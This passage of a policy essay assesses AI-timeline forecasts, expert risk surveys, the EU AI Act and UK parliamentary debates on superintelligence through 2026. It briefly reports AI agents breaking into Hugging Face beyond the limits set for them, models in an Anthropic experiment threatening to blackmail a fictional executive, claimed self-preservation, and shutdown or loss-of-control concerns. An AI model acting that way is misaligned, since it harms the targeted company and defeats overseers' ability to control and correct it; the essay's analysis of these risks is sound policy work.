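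*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that machine-learning researchers saw a 50 per cent chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years. Bentley wrote that it all sounded very familiar and would be just as inaccurate as earlier forecasts.

Shannon had named a machine and a deadline, so by 1976 anyone could see that he was wrong. The researchers' forecast of a 50 per cent chance within 45 years is harder to refute, because arrival in either 2035 or 2090 would not show that they had misjudged the odds. Their nearer forecasts are easier to check. They expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within about six years, but in 2022 no robot could. Some of their other forecasts, such as retail work by 2031 and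 surgery by 2053, cannot be checked yet.

Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, first published in 2016 when the foundation was called Open Philanthropy, gives two possible reasons why the early forecasters went wrong. The first AI researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could find them in chess as easily as anywhere else. Some also thought it might be fairly easy to learn how the human mind works. The first mistake is close to the one Brooks warns about, judging a system's wider competence by a single task.

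### The same questions over eight years

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has now repeated its survey three times. Respondents have given very different answers to two similar-sounding questions. One is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is when it will be possible to automate every occupation.

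The group collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news site's article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the results. The previous round is the subject of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace (2024) published with several colleagues. These are the years by which researchers, taken together, saw a 50 per cent chance of each event:

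| Answers collected | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines could take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

For the first question, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 come from forecasts of an earlier date. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also went to authors from six conferences and journals, up from two, so part of the change may reflect who answered.

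The gap between the columns makes these dates hard to rely on. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply by 2042, they can do every occupation by then too. Yet the second question produced a date 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain some of it. Bentley was right to distrust the precision of such numbers. A politician can make the same researchers sound alarmed by quoting only 2042, or relaxed by quoting only 2098.

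Other surveys worded their questions differently, so their dates don't belong in the table. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about a less demanding milestone, a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecasts were an even chance that AI could automate 90 per cent of the tasks humans are paid to do in 25 years, and 99 per cent in 50.

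*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which 296 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant work by 2060. Some people who had answered in 2016 were also surveyed again, and their date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. In the years around Bentley's essay, then, researchers' forecasts were holding steady or moving later, as a sceptic would have expected, and they moved earlier only afterwards.

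By October 2026, some researchers considered general AI a present reality rather than a forecast. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews, which defined general AI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent said it already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, but 52 per cent thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and it mainly shows that researchers disagree about what AI can do now as well as about its future.

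### Slower forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) about AI through its LEAP panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives later dates than AI Impacts. It defines general AI as a system better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and reports a median arrival year of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

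Even these dates look earlier than they are, because they apply only if general AI arrives before 2100. The experts put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Half of 80 is 40, so by 2050 they see only about a 40 per cent chance, and their even-odds date must be later. (This is approximate, since medians from different questions don't combine exactly.)

The Forecasting Research Institute also reported that its panel saw a 23 per cent probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It changed that wording after a reader objected that the question had asked something else, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. Their average answer would be 23 per cent if they all expected the panel to agree and saw a 23 per cent chance that it would agree on "rapid". But it would be the same even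 if they were all certain that progress would be moderate, as long as they were also certain that 23 per cent of their colleagues would call it rapid.

Portfolio adds that the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, and that the public expects less than the experts in 71 per cent of the forecasts. For example, the experts think generative AI will assist 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median is 10 per cent. So far, the forecasts of slower progress that can be checked have not done well. The institute itself wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks usually improve faster than the work they imitate, so the forecasts about working hours may do better.

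### What a bad record supports

Bentley used Shannon's failure as a reason to stop worrying about early dates. But if forecasts are unreliable, that applies to late dates too.

Suppose a forecaster's best guess for the arrival of general AI is 2061, and her uncertainty is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. This gives about a 2 per cent chance of arrival before 2030. If Bentley persuades her that forecasters deserve much less trust and she doubles the standard deviation to 30 years, that chance rises to about 15 per cent. The chance of arrival after 2092 rises by the same amount. Accepting his point about forecasters' record therefore gives her more reason to prepare than she had before.

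Bentley could answer that the old forecasts were all too early, so the whole curve should move later as well as widen. That would be fair to forecasters of Shannon's generation, but it fits the recent record badly. AI Impacts' respondents have moved their date earlier in every round, and the forecasting institute thinks its experts expect too little.

People who build things also underestimate them. Wilbur Wright admitted in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Neither this story nor Shannon's proves much about AI.

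Brundage drew the sounder conclusion in the same 2018 volume. He cited the same survey as Bentley to show how widely experts disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. He then asked which conditions would have to hold for it to go well, so his argument doesn't depend on an arrival date.

### What the builders believe

Bentley complained that the public debate leaves out the people who build AI, but in his conclusion he dismisses forecasts even from world experts. The respondents to the 2017 survey were machine-learning researchers, the group he wanted legislators to hear.

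The two positions are compatible, since an engineer may understand well what today's systems can do without knowing when better ones will arrive. But then engineers also have no special authority to rule out early arrival, and Bentley's assurance that there will be no singularities is another expert forecast.

His complaint had some basis in 2018, when the best-known people raising the alarm were a physicist, a philosopher and an entrepreneur. It no longer did after May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives the text and lists Bengio as a signatory. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind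 also signed, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* The statement gives no date or probability, which probably made it easier to sign. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign it.

In September 2026, several people who had worked on leading models gave much more specific warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows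 how to estimate it".

These prominent people chose to speak, so surveys give a better idea of what their colleagues think. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Portfolio reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent in the latest round. The means are higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more.

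These answers cover disempowerment as well as extinction. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was to turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and the median answer was 2 per cent. Because the questions differed, the rise from 2 to 10 per cent is not a reliable measure of growing fear.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample contains too few from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, but people who go to such an event are presumably more worried than most.

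Many of the worried researchers are also hopeful. In the 2023 round, Grace and her colleagues found that 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Researchers also disagree about the best pace of development. Asked in 2024 which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace.

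Legislators who took Bentley's advice to listen to the builders would therefore hear different answers. They would fairly often hear that the risk, which Bentley had told them was a fantasy, is neither certain nor negligible.

### The predicted collapse

Bentley's cycle is right about the history of AI funding, which collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s after AI had failed to do what its promoters promised. *AI Perception Vs Reality* cites the historian Thomas Haigh, who attributes the second collapse to excessive hype. But regulation did not cause either collapse, since there were hardly any laws on AI at the time. Bentley added the link to regulation himself, and his advice to legislators depends on it.

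In AIhub's *Can we avoid another AI winter* (March 2020), several researchers were still discussing the risk of another collapse. One of them, Michela Milano, said that everyone was aware of the hype and that it was partly useful, because funding had increased. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper two months later.

Total private investment in AI did fall in both 2022 and 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Private investment in generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code, then reached 33.9 billion dollars in 2024, more than eight times its 2022 level, according to the index's 2025 edition. The largest technology companies now spend far more than that on data centres and equipment. Tom's Hardware, citing figures compiled by the Financial Times, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about 725 billion dollars in 2026, up from 410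 billion the year before.

A collapse could still come. In November 2024, the analysts who chart technologies on a "hype cycle" estimated that enthusiasm for generative AI had just passed its peak. *AI Hype*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, lists warning signs seen in earlier bubbles, chiefly high valuations and little revenue. By its figures, investors valued a typical software company at about 12 times its revenue, OpenAI at about 46 times, and some AI start-ups at 150 times.

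OpenAI's ratio of valuation to revenue has since fallen because its revenue has grown faster than its valuation. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion dollars, and Axios put its annual recurring revenue near 70 billion. If both reports are right, the ratio is about 20, which is still high for a software company.

The spending on data centres is harder to justify. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than 65 billion dollars a year. Together with OpenAI's 70 billion, that is less than a fifth of what the four technology companies planned to spend in 2026. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because data centres last for years and also serve other customers.

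Bentley gave no date for the collapse he predicted, so eight years without one do not refute him. But legislators who waited for it would have missed the period in which AI changed most. A financial crash would not settle whether advanced AI is possible or dangerous. The internet kept growing while the Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. A crash in AI shares would slow research that depends on enormous spending, but the models already trained would still exist.

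### Whether alarm distracts

The most serious charge against talk of superintelligence is that it distracts from the people AI is harming now. Bentley had unsafe cars and polarising news feeds in mind. The security expert Bruce Schneier has made a similar complaint from a different political direction, asking whether anyone should listen to rich futurists who play down climate change because they are already thinking about colonies on Mars.

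Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its immediate effects on society, and still others about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked how much the participants worried about different risks.

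Headlines about catastrophe raised participants' concern about catastrophe but left their concern about present harms unchanged. If attention were a fixed quantity, concern about present harms should have fallen. Participants in general worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence of how headlines affect readers, because participants were randomly assigned the headlines they saw, but it is weaker evidence about parliaments. Survey participants can say they are very concerned about every risk, while a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence cannot spend that morning on hiring software. Reading a few headlines is also very different from seeing years of news coverage. The participants were members of the public, not the legislators, officials or research funders whose time and money are scarce.

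Surveys of researchers show the same combination of worries. In AI Impacts' latest round, 83 per cent thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A researcher could have a different main concern and still give extinction a 10 per cent chance.

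Bentley's advice to ignore alarm also rests on a judgement about which mistake is worse. Häggström (2024), in *On optimism and pessimism*, argued that too much optimism may lead decision-makers to press on recklessly with unsafe technology, and that the extra caution from too much pessimism is less obviously catastrophic. He thought pessimism could also do harm, because it can discourage people who might otherwise solve the problem, and because a country that expects all others to race ahead has less reason to hold back itself. Bentley did not mention these harms, which have little to do with distraction.

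### From uses to models

For a few years, the European Parliament's work on AI went roughly as Bentley would have wanted. In February 2019, members voted 572 to 54, with 45 abstentions, for a resolution on industrial policy that praised AI and robotics as drivers of innovation and called for a "human-centred approach" (*Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, 2019).

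On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation "laying down harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence" (European Parliament, 2022). The proposal sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, imposed strict duties on others, such as choosing between job applicants, and left most of the rest almost unregulated. That November Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament leading a parliamentary report on AI, presented his draft. He wanted regulators to help shift public debate towards AI's benefits, and Research Professional News' *German politician describes most artificial intelligence systems now in use* quotes him calling most current systems "almost or completely risk-free".

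Rules about uses are hard to apply to a system that has no particular use. ChatGPT could draft a love letter, a job rejection and a computer program within five minutes, and its makers could not list in advance what people would do with it. Governments had begun discussing such systems before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but afterwards the systems became one of the main subjects of dispute in the negotiations.

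The final Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must document how a model works and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regardless of what the model is used for.

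In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that developers must always consider: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The code lists self-improvement, deception and the pursuit of power among the possible sources of this risk.

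These are close to the ideas that Bentley had told the Parliament to leave to the cinema. Seven years later they were in an official guide to European law. This shows that the European institutions did not follow his advice, but not that the danger is real, since officials can be wrong too. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the duties in the Act and show in some other way how they do so.

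The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to delay its rules about uses. According to the National Law Review, the main duties for high-risk AI now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. So the part of the law that most resembles Bentley's proposal will apply more than two years after the part he would have considered a distraction. The delay happened because companies had complained about the burden and the technical standards they needed in order to comply were not ready, not because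 of alarm about superintelligence.

### The certification he asked for

Bentley wanted certificates for well-defined tasks, and new tests whenever an AI learned or changed. The Act contains a version of both. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must check that it meets the requirements, and a substantial change requires a new check. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, providers do the checking themselves. The Act requires outside inspectors mainly where product law already required them, as with many medical devices, and for some systems that identify people by their faces or bodies.

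He also asked where the road tests for driverless cars were. These came through vehicle law in 2022, when the Commission set out how manufacturers must test and document fully automated cars before authorities approve them. Approval was at first limited to small production runs. His demand about polarising news feeds led to a weaker measure in the Digital Services Act, also of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on public debate and offer at least one feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user.

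In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Arkoudas defends Bentley's approach with examples from ordinary software. In the United States, the nuclear regulator oversees software in reactors, the aviation regulator software in aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration software in medical devices. Each knows what failure means in its own field. Arkoudas thinks one law for all AI makes as little sense as one law for all software.

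The argument is strong for a program that controls a reactor valve. It is weaker for a model that a thousand companies build into their products, because a fault in the model reaches all of those products and no sector's regulator is responsible for finding it. An opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc goes further, arguing that certifying something as safe requires knowing what it should and should not do, which nobody can say of a model meant for everything. It concludes that a "safe frontier model" is an oxymoron and that certifying one would be ineffective and dangerous.

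Bentley might have agreed, since he also thought that only well-defined tasks could be certified. But in 2018 he could assume that AI would consist of specialised programs, each with its own task to certify. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test rather than doing a job for a customer, and no certificate for a particular use would have covered them.

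## How UK parliamentary committees set general AI aside

British governments have so far done roughly what Bentley recommended and left most AI to the regulators of the fields that use it. Two parliamentary committees supported this approach in 2016 and 2018 by advising against new laws for AI as a whole. The first treated general AI as an open question. The second didn't call it impossible either, but mostly excluded it through its report's definition of "AI".

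### One paragraph in 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began the inquiry that led to *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) in March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The committee had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, but the government could not produce one. Members received 67 written submissions, questioned 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind in London.

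Their report came out on 12 October and deals mostly with jobs, skills, ethics and research funding. Members treated the AI of the day as narrow. They borrowed the phrase "specialised tricks" from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and noted that AlphaGo could do nothing except play Go. Their working definition, software that specialises in a single area or task, came from a submission by Transpolitica, a transhumanist think tank. (Transhumanists hope that technology will take people beyond their biological limits, so the group was an unlikely source for so modest a definition.)

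The committee mentioned general AI in a paragraph on translation. Machine translation was improving, it wrote, but machines struggled with syntax and did not understand what they translated. It said that understanding would require general AI, which "has not yet been developed", and that people still disagreed about when it might arrive and whether it was possible at all. The committee then quoted Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who had written that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "a mistake, and potentially our worst mistake ever".

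The example was soon out of date. Two weeks before the report came out, Google had announced a translation system built on neural networks that made far fewer errors than its predecessor. People still dispute whether such systems understand anything, but the committee's judgement did not depend on that. It had said only, and correctly, that general AI did not exist and that nobody knew whether it would.

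The committee had also heard from people who took the danger seriously. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) from 24 May opens with a list of evidence that includes a joint submission from four organisations concerned with existential risk, among them Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the institute testified in person, and members drew on his evidence about opaque decisions, medical privacy and governance.

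The joint submission proposed a "Warnock-style" commission, named after the philosopher Mary Warnock, who led an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology from 1982 to 1984. Her inquiry produced a rule that scientists may not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when they could keep one alive for only about two days. This precedent has an obvious appeal for people worried about general AI, because Warnock's group settled a moral question before the technology made it urgent.

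The committee recommended something similar, a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. It thought it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but it wanted the commission to advise on any regulation needed to set "limits to its progression", which goes well beyond rules for particular uses. The committee also described work by DeepMind and Oxford researchers on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to prevent them. This is the shutdown problem that Häggström raised in Brussels a year later, although the committee treated it as ordinary safety engineering.

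Tania Mathias, the acting chair, was less dismissive of science fiction than Bentley later was. According to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*, she said AI was still far from the robots of *Star Wars* but "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact". UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* dates the government's reply to 16 January 2017. No standing commission was set up at the Turing Institute, but ministers later created a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation with some of the same tasks.

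### How the Lords arrived at "mundane"

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords set up a larger inquiry under its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), went to the printers on 13 March 2018. The Brussels collection is dated thirteen days later, so the peers cannot have taken their view from Bentley's printed essay.

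The House of Lords committee began with the government's definition of AI as technologies that can perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating. It added that current systems usually learn. Neither the definition nor the addition excludes general AI, which would also perform such tasks.

A page later, after distinguishing general from narrow AI, the committee said it would use "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems unless it stated otherwise. It explained that narrow systems had advanced greatly and were likely to affect people's lives the most, whereas there had been "little to no progress in the development of artificial general intelligence". For the last claim, it cited one written submission, from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

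The peers put general AI outside their main subject because they saw no progress towards it. They did not say it was impossible to build, and their description of it allows for a machine that might surpass humans.

The phrase was a defensible account of the research up to early 2018. Google's researchers had published the transformer on 12 June 2017, seventeen days before the Lords appointed the committee, but they had presented it as a better way to translate. OpenAI's first GPT model came out two months after the committee reported. The committee's use of the phrase is harder to defend. A lack of past progress is a reason to study something else first, but it is a poor guide to the next ten years in a field where the peers themselves said progress had recently been rapid.

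### Hollywood and the GM scare

The second chapter of the committee's report covers public beliefs about AI. The peers wrote that anyone who relied on films and newspapers might picture AI as a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions". Many witnesses who worked on AI blamed Hollywood and sensational reporting. Some added that such stories drew attention to "threats which are still remote", such as superintelligence, and away from more immediate problems. The committee cited John Naughton, a professor of the public understanding of technology, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh for this point. Walsh had his own concerns about AI and had helped to organise a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons.

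Several other witnesses had more to gain from public optimism about AI. They feared that the technology would face the same hostility as genetically modified crops had in the 1990s, and they wanted the public to hear more about its benefits. The committee cited Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, among others for this view. She returned to the subject eight years later with a different concern.

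Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič made the opposite complaint, telling the peers that scientists exaggerated AI's potential in order to win research grants. The statistician David Spiegelhalter complained of "utter puff" in the media but thought researchers were ultimately responsible for making things clear. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times said that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed an article twice as many clicks. The committee did not side with the industry, concluding that the government should not try to promote an entirely positive view of AI and should explain the risks while building public confidence.

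All this may explain why people fear superintelligence, but it has no bearing on whether the fear is justified. Disaster films about asteroids are often silly, even though asteroids are a real danger.

The committee wrote in its summary that many hopes and fears about AI are "out of kilter with reality". Although it had discussed superintelligent machines, it believed the real opportunities and risks to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Witnesses in the second chapter had called superintelligence remote, and in the summary the committee adopted that judgement as its own.

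The conclusion is also partly true by definition, because if "AI" means narrow AI, its risks cannot include a superintelligence that escapes control. The committee did mention superintelligent machines in the same sentence, so it was also making a judgement about priorities. But its opening chapters offered little evidence for a question of such importance: one submission on the lack of progress and two on distraction.

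The committee's account of the mundane risks holds up much better. Its report opens with an imagined day in which a member of Parliament says that someone has faked a video of her, a customer does not notice that the helpful "Sarah" on the telephone is software, and a fraudulent email copies the writing style of the recipient's partner. All three have since become familiar. For the email, the committee cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by 26 experts whose first author was Brundage of the Brussels panel. Two of the institutions behind that report, in Oxford and Cambridge, also study existential risk, which had evidently not stopped them from studying near-term dangers.

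The peers were also more careful than Bentley about AI winters. They expected the excitement to fade at some point, but thought investment would probably continue this time because companies were already using AI in products. Investment has continued so far.

The committee wrote in its report that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. Verdict, a technology news site, overlooked this moderate position and reported that the committee wanted AI regulated "before it gets out of hand".

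The Lords committee knew the case for worrying about superintelligence but gave it a low priority. Bostrom spoke at a meeting in Parliament in July 2017, just after the Lords had appointed the committee. That November, its members visited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which studies AI's opportunities and risks over the coming decades.

### A definition the Lords objected to

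The government replied in June 2018, accepting much of the report but rejecting the peers' complaint about how it defined autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand a commander's broader intent, which is close to requiring general AI. Under that definition, Britain could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not plan to have any. The peers had objected that most other governments used a less demanding definition, and that Britain's made it hard to take part in international debates on such weapons. The ministry said it had no plans to change the definition.

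The committee had recognised that a definition can exclude a problem from policy even as the machines keep improving, but it did not apply that lesson to its own use of "AI".

In December 2020 the House of Lords Liaison Committee published a follow-up report, *No Room for Complacency*. It recommended a cabinet committee to coordinate AI policy, more retraining for workers, and practical standards to replace general statements about ethics. Although OpenAI had published its GPT-3 paper seven months earlier, the Liaison Committee was still focused on how well the government was carrying out the 2018 programme, and had little reason to ask whether narrow and general AI were becoming harder to separate.

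### "Far-off and improbable risks"

ChatGPT led the government to change its priorities before the Lords changed theirs. In November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up an institute to test advanced models. The 2018 committee had recommended a global summit, but on international norms for AI in general.

By then another Lords committee, on communications and digital matters, was studying large language models. It had asked for evidence between July and September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, and it reported in February 2024. The committee wanted the government to turn from hypothetical existential threats to immediate problems such as copyright infringement and misinformation, according to Computing's *House of Lords report on AI urges more positive vision for LLMs*.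 In a press statement quoted in ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks".

The committee itself thought it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. It also noted that nobody had agreed on indicators that would warn of a sudden and uncontrollable rise in capabilities. This is better advice than Bentley's because the committee gave dates and admitted that the government might get no warning. The three-year period ends in February 2027, and the committee may well prove right.

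Tech Monitor reported that some observers were puzzled by the complaint about excessive caution, because they thought the Conservative government had already been fairly hands-off. It had held a summit and hired researchers but passed no law on general-purpose models.

The committee put near-term dangers ahead of existential risk, and cyberattacks came first on its list. Separating the two looked natural in 2024, when a cyberattack meant a criminal using an AI tool. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face two years later fit neither category very well. Their attack was a conventional intrusion into one company, but they were acting outside the limits people had set for them, which is also what the more speculative worries are about.

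### Four debates in four weeks

Members of the House of Lords discussed superintelligence on four days between 8 January and 3 February 2026. A warning by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, about autonomous AI that might evade human control prompted the first debate. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for members. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international agreement to prohibit it.

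Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows how far the tone had changed since 2018. Most speakers, whatever their party, treated loss of control as a serious possibility. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, for helping him prepare, and Baroness Ritchie mentioned its briefings. Baroness Cass said she could leave out some of her quotations because earlier speakers had already used them. An argument is no worse for coming from a campaign group, but when a dozen peers have overlapping briefings, their views should not be counted as independent assessments.

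Baroness Bennett, a Green Party peer, was still sceptical. She saw much hype around general AI and cited experts who think language models will never reach it without a body. She was more worried about society's dependence on fragile systems, and described a power cut that had hit 45,000 households in Berlin that week.

Baroness Harding, who in 2017 had warned the Lords inquiry about a public backlash, now asked for a new Warnock inquiry. She said the AI Security Institute, set up under Sunak and since renamed, was studying what models can do, and somebody also needed to ask what they should do. She did not present this as a change of mind, and it need not have been one. Warnock's report reassured the public about fertility research, so a similar inquiry would also suit someone who mainly feared a backlash.

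On 29 January the peers debated a moratorium. Lord Hunt, a Labour member with support from ControlAI, asked the government to propose an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The speakers in Hansard's record disagreed about nearly everything except that the subject was serious:

- Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not cooperate under President Trump.
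- Lord Tarassenko, who had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Turing Institute, thought it unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on compulsory safety tests.
- Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international regulation the only hope.
- Lord Stevenson did not want the government to suppress superintelligence at all, and asked instead who would regulate it.

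Speakers got some of the evidence wrong. The Bishop of Hereford said that early examples of "super AI" had threatened to blackmail their programmers, but the models in Anthropic's experiment were ordinary commercial ones, and they threatened a fictional executive. Strasburger cited a 2022 survey in which most researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but the bare majority that fits his description came from the 2023 round.

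### Lord Clement-Jones, eight years on

Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 committee, said that day that he remained optimistic about AI's potential but was "increasingly alarmed about our trajectory, particularly in the field of defence". He called superintelligence the explicit goal of the major AI companies and said many experts thought they could reach it within five to ten years. He had joined a call for an international ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed on how to do so safely and the public strongly supported it.

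He also attacked his own committee's 2018 recommendation that existing regulators deal with AI in their respective sectors. According to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he told ministers, "You cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator". He argued that if a system surpasses people in every field, they will already have lost the ability to control it.

He recalled that his committee had recommended an approach like Warnock's, which the government had not followed. He did not mention that the committee had called the real risks mundane. His defence of the committee is still fair, because an inquiry like Warnock's could have prepared the country for several possible futures, including those the committee's members thought remote.

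His alarm deserves some weight because he had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years and had strong reasons not to undermine the best-known report of his career. But some of his evidence was weaker than he made it sound. He cited Bengio's warning that systems show "signs of self-preservation", and the experiments behind such claims have the problems that Summerfield and colleagues described. He also spoke only for himself, so his speech did not withdraw the 2018 report, which thirteen peers had signed.

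Another member of that committee has become impatient with the government. On 4 June 2026, Lord Holmes opened a debate on whether Britain needed an AI law covering all sectors. He said the one-word answer was yes, and he doubted that "wait and see" was ever the best approach to anything (Hansard). The 2018 report had advised against such a law "at this stage", so he could support one now without contradicting the report. Supporting such a law does not commit anyone to a view on superintelligence.

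### What ministers said

The government's position changed less than the chairman's. According to Hansard, a minister told the Lords on 26 January that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and "whether it is achievable". The Commons committee had written almost the same thing about general AI in 2016. But by 2026 the government had the AI Security Institute to watch for superintelligence. The minister said in the same answer that the institute would help to identify "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence".

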